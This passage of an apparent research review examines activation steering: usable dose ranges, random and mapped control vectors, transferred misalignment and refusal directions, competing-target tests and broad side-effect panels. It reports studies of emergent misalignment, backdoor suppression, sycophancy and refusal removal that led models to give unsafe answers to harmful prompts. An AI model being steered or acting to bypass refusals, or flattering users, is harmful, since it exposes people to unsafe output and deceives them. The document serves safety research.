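With R = 40, R_max = 50 and h = 3, the dose is 1.59 times the EC50, or 0.24 for the native direction and 0.38 for the transferred one. Refusals of harmless requests reach their limit at a dose of about 0.31. The native direction is therefore usable from 0.24 to 0.31, and the transferred direction has no usable dose.

The two directions would appear to have identical side effects if compared at the same dose. But at the doses that give the required 40-point rise, the native direction raises refusals of harmless requests by about 2 points and the transferred direction by about 8. If a 10-point rise in these refusals were allowed, the transferred direction would be usable only at doses from 0.38 to 0.39, because mathematics accuracy reaches its limit at 0.39.

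This method requires only the dose at which each side effect reaches its limit, not an EC50 for the side effects. Here those doses are within the measured range, although refusals of harmless requests are still rising steeply when the text becomes incoherent.

Sampling error narrows the range of usable doses. If the unsteered model refuses almost no harmless requests, a 4-point rise measured on 200 prompts has a margin of error of nearly 3 points, so the true rise could exceed 5. The developer would have to stop at a dose of about 0.25 to be confident of staying within the limit, which leaves almost no usable range for the native direction. With 1,500 prompts, the developer could go up to about 0.29.

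Raj applied a rule of this kind to directions steering the same model they were found in, across four models and seven behaviours, each steered both up and down. For each of the 56 combinations, Raj used the rule to choose the dose with the largest intended effect that kept losses on three general ability tests within a limit, allowing for sampling error. With a limit of 1 percentage point, 32 combinations had no usable dose, compared with only one at a limit of 3 points.

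Raj then fixed the chosen doses and tested them on new questions. The intended effects averaged 12.4 points, close to the earlier 12.5. But only 9 of the 24 doses chosen under the 1-point limit still had a clear intended effect and stayed within the limit, compared with 40 of 55 under the 3-point limit. Some of the failures may reflect measurement uncertainty rather than real losses, especially under the 1-point limit.

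Doses that met the 3-point limit still harmed abilities outside the three tests. Accuracy on grade-school math fell by an average of 10 points, although the drop was statistically clear in only 14 of 56 cases, each tested on just 64 questions. Perplexity, a measure of how poorly a model predicts text, rose by an average of 6.6%, and generally by more at higher relative doses.

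## Testing whether the effect comes from the direction

A transferred direction can work at a usable dose even if where it points doesn't matter. Researchers test for this with control directions, such as a random vector of the same length. If the random vector changes the behaviour just as much, using the reference model added nothing useful, and any side effects come from a general disturbance. Two studies that ran such controls on directions transferred between model families got opposite results.

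### What each control rules out

| Control | What researchers add to the recipient | Explanation it rules out |
|---|---|---|
| No steering | Nothing | The behaviour varies this much between runs anyway |
| Native direction | The direction found in the recipient itself | Steering cannot work in this recipient at this layer and dose |
| Random vector | A random vector of equal length | Any disturbance of this size has the effect |
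| Orthogonal vector | A random vector without its component along the native direction | The random vector happened to contain some of the native direction |
| Mapped random vector | A random direction from the reference model, converted with the same map | The map turns any input into an effective vector |
| Shuffled map | The real direction, converted with a map fitted on mismatched pairs | Any map of this form would do |
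| Wrong source or layer | A real direction from another model, behaviour or layer | Any meaningful direction has the effect |

Researchers need to run the unsteered model alongside the steered one, because results can differ between runs. In *Actionable Activation Directions for Detecting and Mitigating Emergent Misalignment*, Syed (2026) generated responses from four unsteered models in two runs. The number of responses containing unrequested code changed by 5 to 11 out of 115.

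Random vectors and orthogonal vectors are almost the same control. In a space of d dimensions, a random vector typically has a cosine similarity of about 1/√d with any fixed direction, which is 0.016 for 4,096 dimensions. Making the random vector orthogonal to the steering direction removes only this small component, so the vector hardly changes. If one control has a large effect and the other doesn't, the difference is most likely due to chance.

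The mapped random vector is a separate test because ridge regression shrinks some axes more than others, so even random inputs come out leaning towards certain axes. If one of those axes drove refusal, any converted vector would cause refusals. Armstrong and colleagues build this control by adding a random direction to the reference model's activations for one set of prompts. They convert the activations with and without the addition, then take the difference between the two averages. *The Platonic Representation Hypothesis in Jacobian-Space* (2026) also uses a shuffled map, fitted after scrambling which concepts correspond between the two models.

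A direction from the wrong source can be a stricter test than a random vector. *Language Steering for Multilingual In-Context Learning* (2026) steered a model on mathematics problems in 12 languages, using vectors of equal length. Average accuracy was 65.9% with each language's own vector, 63.6% with the nearest language's vector, 62.4% with a random vector and 62.1% with the farthest language's. The vector's content mattered, but the right vector beat a random one by only about 3.5 points.

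Researchers can also vary the test instead of the vector. *Evaluating the Semantic Specificity of Representation Steering in Language Models* tests steering on logic rules that the model already applies well. A vector that improves reasoning should leave those answers correct, whereas one that only pushes the model toward a particular label will change some of them.

Control vectors must have the same length as the tested vector. Hewitt (2026), in *Do Not Rely on the Linear Representation Hypothesis*, trained a single vector that steers for a different task at each of four lengths. A direction's effect at one length may therefore be a poor predictor of its effect at another.

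A single random vector is also too few. A direction that is no better than random will still beat all of five random vectors one time in six, and all of 19 one time in 20. Researchers should also confirm that the comparison was run. Pinto planned to include a model only if steering beat random vectors, but the code never checked this. Applying the rule afterwards would have removed one of the eight cells.

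### Syed's misalignment directions

Fine-tuning a model on insecure code can make it misbehave on unrelated requests, an effect called emergent misalignment. Syed fine-tuned four small models on the same set of about 6,000 examples: Qwen (1.5 billion parameters), Gemma (2 billion), Llama (1 billion) and Ministral (3 billion). Syed then measured misalignment by counting the responses that contained code or references to insecure programming, using 115 prompts mostly unrelated to coding. Each model gave 4 such responses before fine-tuning and between 43 and 76 afterwards.

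The misalignment direction was the fine-tuned model's mean activation minus the original model's, at the last layer and the final token of the prompt. To test what it captured, Syed fine-tuned another copy of the Qwen model on secure code. The direction from that copy separated the fine-tuned model from the original with an effect size of 0.0, compared with 95.5 for insecure code. This suggests that the misalignment direction reflects insecure code rather than fine-tuning in general. But the check is worth repeating, because fine-tuning on any data normally shifts activations a little, which makes an effect of zero surprising.

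Syed subtracted the direction at 0.25, 0.5 and 1 times its length and reported the best result. To transfer directions, Syed fitted ridge maps on the same 115 prompts later used for testing. The table lists all four native directions and the six transferred directions that had a substantial effect. It marks a control "Pass" if the control achieved less than half of the real effect. An effect counted as specific only if every control passed.

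| Direction | Responses with code | Change | Random | Orthogonal | Wrong layer or source |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Native, Qwen | 70 → 32 | −38 | Pass | Pass | Pass |
| Native, Llama | 83 → 32 | −51 | Pass | Pass | Pass |
| Native, Ministral | 55 → 17 | −38 | Pass | Pass | Pass |
| Native, Gemma | 49 → 28 | −21 | Fail | Pass | Pass |
| Gemma to Qwen | 70 → 27 | −43 | Fail | Pass | Fail |
| Qwen to Llama | 79 → 33 | −46 | Fail | Fail | Fail |
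| Gemma to Llama | 79 → 56 | −23 | Fail | Fail | Fail |
| Qwen to Ministral | 55 → 30 | −25 | Fail | Fail | Pass |
| Gemma to Ministral | 55 → 35 | −20 | Fail | Fail | Fail |
| Ministral to Llama | 82 → 69 | −13 | Fail | Fail | Fail |

For the native directions in Qwen, Llama and Ministral, random and orthogonal vectors changed at most two responses. Gemma's native direction failed the test against the default random vector but passed against three others. The remaining six transferred directions changed the count by at most one response.

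Syed concludes that the transferred effects are real but not specific. The converted vectors suppress unrequested code, but largely by disturbing the recipient model rather than by targeting misalignment. Syed expects a correction system built on them to affect other abilities unpredictably, though the study did not measure any such effects.

The transfers would have looked much better if judged by recovery alone. The direction transferred from Gemma to Qwen removed code from 43 responses, 113% of the native effect, and the one from Qwen to Llama reached 90%. Syed notes that Jiralerspong and Bricken (2026), who transferred a sycophancy direction between Llama and Qwen, ran no random or orthogonal controls. A study without those controls could not have detected this problem.

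Syed reports the controls only as passes and failures, so we can't conclude that random vectors worked as well as the transferred directions. In the transfer from Gemma to Qwen, the random vector must have removed code from at least 22 responses, but that could be far fewer than 43. In the weakest case, from Ministral to Llama, a reduction of seven responses was enough for a failure, although the unsteered Llama model's count had changed by 11 between runs.

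### Why random vectors may have worked

Syed suggests that the recipients may be sensitive to disturbances near the misalignment direction. But in Qwen, Llama and Ministral, random vectors as long as the native direction did almost nothing, while random vectors matched to the transferred directions worked. Random vectors carry no content, so length most likely explains the difference. Syed did not rescale the converted vectors, so the map determined their length. The paper and its appendix do not report vector lengths, so readers cannot check this explanation.

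The map's penalty may also explain why some reference models worked better than others. Directions from Gemma had an effect in all three other models, while those from Llama had none anywhere. Syed attributes this to differences in how the models represent misalignment, and recommends Gemma and Qwen as reference models. However, Syed used a penalty of 1 for every pair, and Gemma models usually have much larger activations than Llama models. If Syed did not rescale the activations first, the same penalty would have shrunk Llama's directions far more. The penalty would not explain why no transferred direction worked in Gemma.

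Syed added the vectors to the last layer's output at the final prompt token, which probably made their content less important. The model uses that output only to choose the next token, so the change can directly affect only the first token of the response. Later tokens change only because they follow a different opening. If the fine-tuned models tended to open with code, any vector large enough to change the first token could have removed the code.

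The outcome measure also counted a response as improved if it contained no code, so a general disturbance that made responses irrelevant or garbled would usually have passed as an improvement. Syed describes excluding incoherent outputs but does not report rates. Poppi and colleagues' image experiments had the same weakness, because a random vector could seem to improve safety by damaging images in general.

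Producing misaligned behaviour would be a harder test, but even the native directions mostly did not produce it. Adding them to the original models raised the count from 4 to 14 in Qwen and left it at 4 in the other three.

### Controls in the refusal experiments

Armstrong and colleagues found almost no effect from their controls. When they added vectors to make recipients refuse harmless prompts, random directions recovered 1% of the native effect and mapped random directions 0%. The result held at every dose they tried:

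| Vector | 0 | 0.1 | 0.2 | 0.4 | 0.8 | 1.2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Native | 2% | 9% | 27% | 66% | 88% | 74% |
| Transferred, map fitted on ordinary questions | 2% | 7% | 21% | 45% | 62% | 53% |
| Transferred, harmful and harmless prompts added | 2% | 10% | 28% | 67% | 80% | 67% |
| Mapped random | 2% | 2% | 2% | 3% | 4% | 2% |

The columns are doses relative to activation length, and the values are average refusal rates over ten recipients. Even a random vector 1.2 times as long as a typical activation hardly ever caused a refusal.

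The experiments differ from Syed's in almost every respect:

| | Syed | Armstrong and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Size of recipients | 1 to 3 billion parameters | 1 to 72 billion parameters |
| Layer | Last | Halfway, or three quarters in one model |
| Prompts used to fit the map | The 115 test prompts | 5,400 ordinary questions, plus up to 512 harmful and harmless prompts |
| Map penalty | Fixed at 1 | Chosen from 11 values by prediction error |
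| Vector length | Set by the map, not reported | 0.1 to 0.8 times the median activation length in the main tests |
| Tokens steered | Final prompt token | Every token |
| Outcome | Fewer responses with code | More refusals of harmless prompts |
| Effect of random vectors | At least half of the transferred effect | 1% of the native effect |

Model size is unlikely to be the explanation. The refusal experiments used three of Syed's four models, before fine-tuning, as recipients. When the fitting data included harmful and harmless prompts, every recipient averaged at least 97% recovery.

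The measured outcome, refusal, is a more plausible explanation. A refusal is a specific kind of response that a disrupted model is unlikely to produce by accident, so it is a good test of whether a direction has the intended content. It also means that random vectors could have badly disrupted the recipient models in other ways without changing the result.

Armstrong and colleagues also ran controls when removing refusal, which is closer to Syed's task because both suppress a behaviour. Removing random directions again had almost no effect, at most 4% of the native direction's. A safety classifier flagged 53% of responses to harmful prompts as unsafe when the researchers removed the native direction, compared with 6–8% when they removed random directions or did not steer the model.

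Removing a random direction is a weak control. Removal subtracts only the activation's component along that direction, and for a random direction in 4,096 dimensions that component is typically 1.6% of the activation's length. Removing a random direction therefore disturbs the activation much less than removing one that the model uses heavily, so the result provides little evidence about the effects of random vectors of equal length.

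Coverage, or how well the fitting prompts suit a direction, could explain why a transferred direction is weak, but not why random vectors are strong. When Armstrong and colleagues fitted a map only on school mathematics, the transferred refusal direction became about as ineffective as a random vector. In Syed's experiments, both transferred and random vectors had large effects, which suggests that the cause was the length of the vectors, where the steering was applied or the outcome measure. Poor coverage may have contributed by removing the direction's content and leaving only the disturbance.

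Native directions can fail the same controls. In *Ghost Hunt*, Harabor, Ye and colleagues (2026) tried to switch off backdoors in 16 models with up to 8 billion parameters. A direction based on six questions from Anthropic's work on detecting backdoors did no better than random directions, although one built from the backdoor's own trigger worked better. If a transferred direction does no better than random directions, researchers should check whether the native one also fails before attributing the failure to the map.

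### A comparison that could settle the question

In a decisive experiment, researchers would test every vector on the same recipient, layer, token positions and prompts, after rescaling all vectors to the native direction's length. They would fit the maps on prompts not used for testing, include at least 19 random vectors, and repeat the comparison at several lengths. Syed's fine-tuned models would be suitable recipients because their native directions mostly passed the controls.

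If length was the problem, random vectors should have almost no effect at the native length. If the transferred direction still suppressed code at that length, the effect would be specific to that direction, and Syed's negative result would have come from using vectors that were too long. If the transferred direction also stopped suppressing code, the map probably failed to preserve its content. If random vectors still suppressed code at the native length, something other than length would be the cause, but that would contradict Syed's own results with native directions.

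Repeating the experiment at a middle layer and at every token would test whether steering only the first token made the direction unimportant. An output should count as a success only if it is a good answer and contains no code, which would exclude garbled text. Researchers should also publish the size of every control's effect and the length of every vector.

Sadeghi and Becker compare steering directions at a fixed level of side effects rather than at equal length. Their comparison is closer to what a developer needs to know, but it cannot replace one at equal length, because a random vector may need a very different length to reach the same level of side effects.

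### Agarwal's win rate

Agarwal (2026), in *Cross-Architecture Steering Transfer in Language Models*, tested transferred directions for a range of concepts. According to Armstrong and colleagues, Agarwal concluded that transfer succeeds for most concepts in models above about 1.7 billion parameters and degrades below that size. Armstrong and colleagues did not see this degradation in their two smallest recipient models, which had recoveries of 97% and 102%.

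According to Pinto, Agarwal reports a win rate of 71.0%. That figure means little without the unsteered model's win rate on the same test. If that rate were 70%, for example, steering would have added only one percentage point.

The 71% also comes from choosing the best of at most four usable positive doses for each pair. At one fixed dose, the same method produced an average change of −0.004. Pinto draws no conclusion from this difference because Agarwal does not publish the variance of the individual results. Pinto does warn that picking the best of several noisy measurements inflates the result.

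Suppose, for example, that steering has no effect and the true win rate is 60% at every dose. If researchers test four doses, each on a different set of 100 prompts, each measured rate has a standard error of about 4.9 points. The highest of the four rates will be about 5 points too high on average, so the direction would appear to raise the win rate to about 65%. Choosing the dose on one set of prompts and measuring its effect on another would remove this bias.

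### Comparing a vector with its closest rival

A direction can outperform every random vector and still control something broader than the behavior it is named for. A refusal vector might make a model more cautious in general. Xu and Sun (2026), in *Steering Vectors for Competing Ethical Frameworks Are Interchangeable*, propose a "competing-target test", which compares a vector with one built in the same way for a rival target.

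They steered three models with 7 to 9 billion parameters toward two ethical theories. In Kantian deontology, whether an act is right depends on whether it follows the right kind of rule, while in act utilitarianism it depends on how much welfare results. To build each vector, they compared activations under an instruction to apply one theory with activations under a neutral instruction to decide and give reasons. They then steered the models on eight new moral dilemmas, and another model scored every response from 0 to 1 for its use of each theory.

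If Y_K is the Kantian score, and v_K and v_U are the Kantian and utilitarian vectors, the specificity of the Kantian vector is:

Spec(K) = Y_K(v_K) − Y_K(v_U)

Xu and Sun calculate Spec(U) in the same way from the utilitarian scores and average it with Spec(K). Suppose v_K raises the Kantian score by 0.30 and the utilitarian score by 0.28, while v_U raises them by 0.29 and 0.30. Suppose also that random vectors change neither score. Both vectors look effective compared with the random ones, but Spec(K) is 0.01, Spec(U) is 0.02, and the average is 0.015. Nearly all of the effect comes from something the two vectors share, which the subtraction removes.

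Before the test, Xu and Sun set 1/12 (0.083) as the smallest useful difference. They counted a pair of vectors as interchangeable if the upper 95% confidence limit of the average difference fell below that value and a second statistical test gave the same result. This avoids treating a failure to find a difference in noisy data as evidence that there is none. They also tested ordinary instructions in the prompt to confirm that the scoring could detect differences between the frameworks.

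Instructions separated the two frameworks by 0.74 to 0.98 points, but the vectors did not. In all three models, the separation fell below the limit for every combination of dose and construction method, and the highest upper confidence limit was 0.05. At the larger dose, 5–31% of the paired responses were identical word for word.

This result is partly due to weak steering. The largest dose was a sixth to a half of the natural difference between activations under the two kinds of instruction, and most of the vectors hardly changed either score. Three configurations had seemed useful on the development dilemmas, but their gains disappeared on the new ones.

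Xu and Sun got more informative results when they repeated the test at larger doses, using the vectors' natural length and twice that length. Only two pairs of vectors reached the limit, both in one model. In each pair, the utilitarian vector lowered the utilitarian score, and the Kantian vector lowered it further. The test can detect a specific vector, because vectors for an optimistic and a pessimistic tone separated at twice their natural length in every model. Their separation was 25% to 40% of what instructions achieved.

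The ethical vectors may have failed because little of each vector was specific to its framework. The component that distinguished the two frameworks made up only 5–8% of each vector's squared length, and most of the rest matched a general request to apply some ethical framework. Steering with the distinguishing component alone worked better, but it achieved at most 40% of the effect of instructions before the responses deteriorated.

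A second scoring model produced the same classifications, but its Kantian scores correlated only weakly with the first model's (0.22 to 0.34). The study also covers only two frameworks, so other behaviours may be easier to separate.

Xu and Sun tested only native vectors, but developers could adapt the method to transferred ones. For example, they might compare a refusal direction with a direction for giving a warning or admitting ignorance. They would build both directions in the reference model, convert them with the same map, and compare them at the same length in the recipient. They would then repeat the test with native versions of both directions. If the test distinguished the native directions but not the transferred ones, the map would probably have lost the difference between them.

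A map can make two rival directions nearly identical by shrinking the axis on which they differ. For example, the directions (3, 1) and (3, −1) have a cosine similarity of 0.8. If the map shrinks the second component to a fifth of its size, they become (3, 0.2) and (3, −0.2), with a cosine similarity of 0.99.

Xu and Sun derive a limit on how much the effects of two such vectors can differ. If the vectors have equal length and cosine similarity c, and effects grow in proportion to dose, the limit is proportional to √(2(1 − c)). In this example, the conversion lowers that factor from 0.63 to 0.13. Developers could therefore calculate the similarity of the converted directions before steering, and refit the map if the similarity is much higher than in the reference model.

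## Measuring side effects across a broad set of behaviours

A transferred direction can outperform random vectors and close alternatives and still change behaviours that nobody meant to change. Researchers look for such changes with a behaviour panel. The largest panels so far have tested native directions, but the same methods would work for transferred ones because the steering takes place in the recipient either way. A developer would test both the native and the transferred direction on the panel and look for side effects that only the transferred one has.

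### Choosing what to measure

A panel for a safety direction needs several kinds of test. Many of the examples in the table come from the SteerScope tests, which *Does Steering Break Your Model?* introduced, and from the benchmark in *SteeringSafety* (Siu, Crispino and colleagues, 2026).

| Kind of test | Changes to look for | Examples |
|---|---|---|
| Abilities | Wrong answers, ignored instructions | MMLU (exam questions), MATH (mathematics problems), IFEval (checkable instructions) |
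| Language quality | Repetitive, awkward or irrelevant text | Ratings of fluency and relevance, perplexity, response length |
| Safety | Harmful compliance, needless refusals, bias, falsehoods | JailbreakBench (harmful and harmless requests), BBQ (stereotypes), TruthfulQA (misconceptions) |
| Treatment of the user | Flattery, agreement with errors, prolonging conversations | DarkBench |
| Close relatives of the intended behaviour | Similar behaviours that change along with it | For refusal: warnings, hedging, questions about the user's purpose |

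*Steering Safely or Off a Cliff?* adds a test of whether the model stays safe under adversarial prompts.

Ability tests can be short. *A Sober Look at Steering Vectors for LLMs* recommends very small versions of popular benchmarks, together with perplexity on well-written text. But small tests can detect only large losses. For example, if steering switches 10% of 200 answers between right and wrong, the margin of error for the change in accuracy is about 4 percentage points.

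Behaviours closely related to the target are easy to leave out of a test panel, because one name often covers several of them. In *Sycophancy Is Not One Thing*, Vennemeyer, Duong and colleagues (2025) measured three behaviours that a single sycophancy score might combine. In sycophantic agreement, the model repeats a user's false claim even though it can produce the right answer. In genuine agreement, it confirms a true claim, and in sycophantic praise, it flatters the user. A direction meant to reduce sycophancy could also stop a model from confirming correct statements, and evaluators with only one test of agreement could mistake this for success.

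### Giving each behaviour a chance to change

The choice of prompts matters as much as the list of behaviours, because a test cannot measure whether a model asks for clarification if every request is clear. Ong and colleagues therefore wrote prompts that give a behaviour an occasion to appear without asking for it. Their six sets contain ambiguous requests ("Book me a flight"), programming tasks, questions about a document, messages from upset customers, creative writing tasks and borderline-harmful requests. The last set includes harmless requests that sound dangerous, so it can reveal both too little refusal and too much. They had no set for tutoring, although it is one of the seven groups of behaviours they scored.

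Averaging over all the prompts can hide a change that occurs in only one set. If steering lowers refusal by 0.6 points on 16 borderline requests and has no effect on the other 80 prompts, the average change is 0.1, which is about the smallest Ong and colleagues could detect. Researchers therefore need to report safety results separately for each prompt set and use more than 16 prompts in the sets that matter most.

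A behaviour's unsteered rate also needs to be far enough from 0% and 100% that steering can raise or lower it. In Vennemeyer and colleagues' main experiments, the unsteered model agreed with nearly every true claim and almost no false ones. Steering towards sycophantic agreement could therefore make the model accept more false claims, but hardly any more true ones. Steering against genuine agreement could make it reject more true claims, but hardly any more false ones. A single tendency to agree would have produced the same results, so these experiments are weak evidence that sycophantic and genuine agreement are separate behaviours.

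A harder set of questions gave better evidence because the unsteered model agreed with misinformation in 49.8% of its answers, which left room for change in either direction. Steering for sycophantic agreement changed that behaviour 4.5 times as much as it changed the more affected of the other two behaviours.

Test conditions should also resemble actual use, as *Towards Reliable Evaluation of Behavior Steering Interventions in LLMs* argues. SteerScope's language tests show that testing only in English can understate side effects. In Gemma-2-2B, a difference-of-means vector had the same intended effect on English prompts as on Chinese, Korean, Italian and Spanish ones, about 0.31 points on a scale from 0 to 2. But the losses of relevance and fluency more than doubled, from 0.27 and 0.26 points in English to 0.61 and 0.58 in the other languages. Relevance fell further in the other languages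 than in English for 11 of the 13 methods compared.

### Scoring 67 behaviours

Ong and colleagues ran the broadest panel on Gemma-3-4B, Gemma-3-12B and Qwen2.5-7B. They computed a difference-of-means direction for each of 67 behaviours, using about 50 pairs of prompts. Between 47 and 52 directions per model reliably changed the behaviour they were computed for, and the analysis of side effects covers only those.

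For each direction, they found the widest range of doses, from negative to positive, at which every sampled response stayed coherent. They tested five evenly spaced doses in that range on 96 prompts, 16 from each set, and generated four responses per prompt at each dose. A separate language model, the judge, then rated every response on all 67 behaviours, mostly on a scale from 1 to 4.

The next step was to fit a straight line for each prompt, relating the score to the dose:

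slope = Σ(α − ᾱ)s / Σ(α − ᾱ)²

Here α is the dose, ᾱ is the average dose, s is the score, and the sums cover all 20 responses to the prompt. The average slope over the prompts, M, measures how strongly steering one behaviour changes another. Multiplying M by the width of the dose range, w, gives the change in score across that range:

Δ = wM

Suppose the doses for one prompt are −0.04, −0.02, 0, 0.02 and 0.04, and the average scores for example-giving are 2.0, 2.1, 2.3, 2.4 and 2.7. The slope is 0.034 / 0.004 = 8.5. The doses span 0.08, so Δ is 8.5 × 0.08 = 0.68 points.

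To test whether an effect could be noise, Ong and colleagues compared the average slope with its variation between prompts:

t = M / (σ / √P)

P is the number of prompts and σ is the standard deviation of their slopes. If the average slope is 8.5 and σ is 20, then t is 4.2 with 96 prompts, which is strong evidence of an effect, but only 2.1 with 24 prompts, which is borderline. The sample size is the number of prompts rather than responses because four responses to the same prompt are not independent evidence about how the model behaves on other prompts.

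Δ measures the change from the strongest negative dose to the strongest positive one. Going from no steering to the strongest dose in one direction would cause about half as much change, so the median side effect of 0.20 to 0.25 points corresponds to roughly 0.10 to 0.13.

Second, a straight-line fit misses damage that occurs at both ends of the dose range. If truthfulness is 3.0 without steering and 2.6 at both the highest and lowest doses, the slope is zero. Ong and colleagues found only slight curvature, but they checked only pairs that already had a significant slope. A developer should also compare the score at the planned dose directly with the unsteered score.

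### One pattern behind many side effects

Between 33% and 50% of the pairs tested showed a significant effect. The number of side effects varied widely between directions. In Gemma-3-4B, steering for initiative changed 36 other behaviours, while steering for detection of harmful intent changed nine. The largest side effect in that model came from steering for clearer explanations of policy, which raised initiative by 1.09 points.

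Many of these side effects were versions of the same change. A single pattern explained about 64% of the variance in the effects in all three models. At one end, the model took more initiative, gave more examples and built up explanations step by step, and at the other, its answers became minimal and punchy.

Two checks suggest that the pattern is not an artefact of overlapping definitions or of a judge that favours long answers. When the judge scored unsteered responses, the strongest pattern explained only 9% to 10% of the variance. In the steered responses, the pattern remained after the scores were corrected for length.

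A count of side effects can therefore be misleading, because a direction that changes 30 behaviours may mostly be making answers longer and more detailed, which could be harmless. But 43% to 50% of the significant effects came mostly from something other than this pattern. Effects on safety behaviours were largely separate from it in the two Gemma models but more closely tied to it in Qwen. So a developer can't infer changes in safety from changes in detail, or assume that a recipient from another family will show the same side effects as those measured in a reference model.

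### Why similar directions can have different side effects

Comparing directions by cosine similarity takes much less computation than running a panel of behavioural tests. Cosine similarity is 1 for two vectors that point the same way and 0 for perpendicular ones. If the direction for concise answers is similar to the direction for refusal, one might expect steering for conciseness to increase refusals.

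Cosine similarity is the same whichever of two behaviours is steered, but the side effects can differ. A measure that gives only one number per pair therefore cannot predict both effects. Ong and colleagues looked at pairs in which steering either behaviour significantly changed the other, and found that the two effects had opposite signs in 18% to 26% of them. In Gemma-3-4B, for example, steering for thoroughness made the model disclose more uncertainty, but steering for disclosure of uncertainty made it less thorough.

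This can happen because the direction that causes a behaviour differs from the direction used to detect it in the model's activations. Suppose an activation consists of two numbers. The steering directions for behaviours A and B are (1, 0) and (0.6, 0.8), with a cosine similarity of 0.6. A's score is the activation's dot product with (1, −1), and B's is its dot product with (0.3, 1). Adding A's steering direction raises B's score by 0.3, but adding B's changes A's score by 0.6 − 0.8 = −0.2.

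Ordinary cosine similarity explained at most 19% of the variation in side effects on behaviours left out of the fit. The best adjusted version explained 23%, but choosing the best version for a model required data on the side effects themselves.

Similarity to the refusal direction was no better as a safety check. Its correlation with the measured effect on refusal was between −0.11 and −0.22, and the margins of error ruled out a moderate positive correlation. *Analysing the Safety Pitfalls of Steering Vectors* (2026) attributes changes in jailbreak success to overlap between steering vectors and the model's refusal directions. The two findings may be compatible, since Ong and colleagues tested borderline requests, not jailbreaks. Either way, low similarity to the refusal direction is not good evidence that a steering direction is safe.

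Comparing a transferred direction with the native direction for the same behaviour is more informative, but the similarity has to be very high. Even at a cosine similarity of 0.9, the difference between two vectors of equal length is 45% as long as either vector, which could easily be enough to give one of them a side effect that the other lacks.

### Forecasting side effects without steering

Ong and colleagues also tried to predict side effects from unsteered text. Their method has four steps:

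1. Collect 1,288 to 2,039 unsteered responses from the model, and record its activations at the steering layer and at a layer four or five layers later.
2. For each behaviour, fit a probe r, a vector that predicts the judge's score from the later activation.
3. Fit a linear propagation map W that predicts the later activation from the earlier one. Unlike the maps used for transfer, it connects two layers of the same model.
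4. Convert the steering direction v with W, and multiply the result by the probe:

predicted effect = (Wv) · r

The measured effect of steering behaviour A on behaviour B can differ from that of B on A, because this method uses the steered behaviour's direction and the affected behaviour's probe. It also covers behaviours that have a probe but no working steering direction.

Among the tenth of effects that the method predicted to be largest, it correctly predicted whether the behaviour would increase or decrease in 68% to 78% of cases. Always guessing the more common outcome would have been right in 50% to 58%.

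The propagation map's advantage over cosine similarity is less certain. Cosine similarity got the sign right for 66% to 75% of the effects it predicted to be largest. On matched cases, the map did slightly better in every model, but each difference was within the margin of error. The map was clearly better at ranking all of a direction's effects, from the most strongly suppressed behaviour to the most strongly increased. It beat ordinary cosine similarity in five of six comparisons, although its correlations with the measured effects were only 0.27 to 0.39.

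The forecast cannot replace a panel, because the top tenth of its predictions included only 18% to 23% of the largest effects. The size of an effect depended mainly on the behaviour being measured. A list of the behaviours that steering usually changes most was better at finding large side effects, but making one requires steering experiments.

Ong and colleagues tested the forecast only on native directions. A developer could apply it to a transferred direction without refitting anything, since W and the probes belong to the recipient. Subtracting the forecast for the native direction leaves the predicted effect of the difference between the two:

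predicted extra effect = W(v_transferred − v_native) · r

However, W is a ridge map, so if a poor transfer adds a component that ordinary activations rarely contain, W may shrink it and the forecast may understate its effect. A large predicted difference would be a reason to examine a behaviour more closely, but behaviours with small predicted differences would still be worth measuring.

### The cost of testing a transferred direction

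With Ong and colleagues' settings, testing one direction takes five doses, four responses per dose and 96 prompts:

5 × 4 × 96 = 1,920 responses

Adding the native direction and five random vectors brings the total to seven directions and 13,440 responses. Rating each response on 67 behaviours takes about 900,000 judgements. Ong and colleagues' computing times suggest that all this would take about 20 GPU-hours for a model of 4 to 12 billion parameters. If zero is one of the five doses, the directions can share the unsteered responses, which reduces the number of responses to 11,136. Using 19 random vectors instead of five would give stronger evidence that an effect is specific, but would raise the number of responses from 13,440 to 40,320.

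Evaluators should test the random vectors on the whole panel. Ong and colleagues tested their random control in only six conditions and with one random seed, although at 7.5 times the usual dose. Their result is good evidence that random vectors of that size do little in those conditions, but weaker evidence about behaviours that break easily or recipient models weakened by fine-tuning.

The developer should also compare native and transferred directions at the same intended effect. One way is to divide each side effect by the intended effect. Suppose the native direction raises refusal by 1.2 points, the transferred direction raises it by 0.8, and both raise wordiness by 0.3. The transferred direction then adds 0.38 points of wordiness per point of refusal, compared with 0.25 for the native direction. This calculation assumes that refusal and wordiness both grow in proportion to the dose,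 so the developer should confirm the result by running both directions at doses that raise refusal by the same amount.

### False alarms from many tests

Steering one behaviour and testing the other 66 at the usual 5% significance level will produce about 3.3 false positives on average, even if the direction changes none of them. If the tests were independent, the chance of at least one false positive would be 97%.

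Ong and colleagues used the Benjamini–Hochberg procedure, which limits the expected share of false alarms among the effects it reports. It ranks the p-values from smallest to largest and compares the p-value at rank k with:

k × 0.05 / (number of tests)

The procedure finds the largest p-value that is no larger than its limit, and counts it and all smaller ones as significant. Suppose the five smallest of 66 p-values are 0.0002, 0.0010, 0.0021, 0.0200 and 0.0400, and the rest are above 0.05. The first five limits are 0.0008, 0.0015, 0.0023, 0.0030 and 0.0038, so the procedure keeps three effects. Uncorrected tests would have kept all five. The stricter Bonferroni correction, which applies the first limit to every test, would have kept only one.

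Ong and colleagues treat effects that are not statistically significant as zero. This is reasonable for mapping general patterns but risky for safety, because a real loss may be too small or too variable to detect. A developer should report the margin of error for every safety behaviour, whether or not the change is significant.

Counting significant effects is also a poor way to compare two directions. If the native direction has 25 and the transferred one has 30, the five extra effects may have just missed the threshold with the native direction. Because both directions are tested on the same prompts, researchers can test directly for side effects added by the transfer by subtracting one slope from the other on each prompt and checking whether the average difference is zero.

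### Errors by the judge

When a language model rates responses, its random errors make side effects harder to detect, but they average out over many responses. Systematic errors, such as rating long answers too highly, do not average out and can make steering appear to have side effects that it does not have.

Ong and colleagues reduced random error by averaging the possible scores, weighted by the judge's probabilities, instead of using a single rating. If the judge gives probabilities of 0.1, 0.2, 0.5 and 0.2 to scores of 1, 2, 3 and 4, the recorded score is 2.8. The judge's scores had a rank correlation of 0.93 with those of a second judge from another model family.

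The judge agreed much less closely with a human rater. One of the researchers rated responses for 15 behaviours by correcting a language model's draft ratings, without seeing the judge's scores. The correlation between the judge's scores and these ratings reached the required 0.70 for only four behaviours, including detection of harmful intent (1.00), and was as low as 0.30. Two language models can therefore agree closely with each other while both differ from a human reader.

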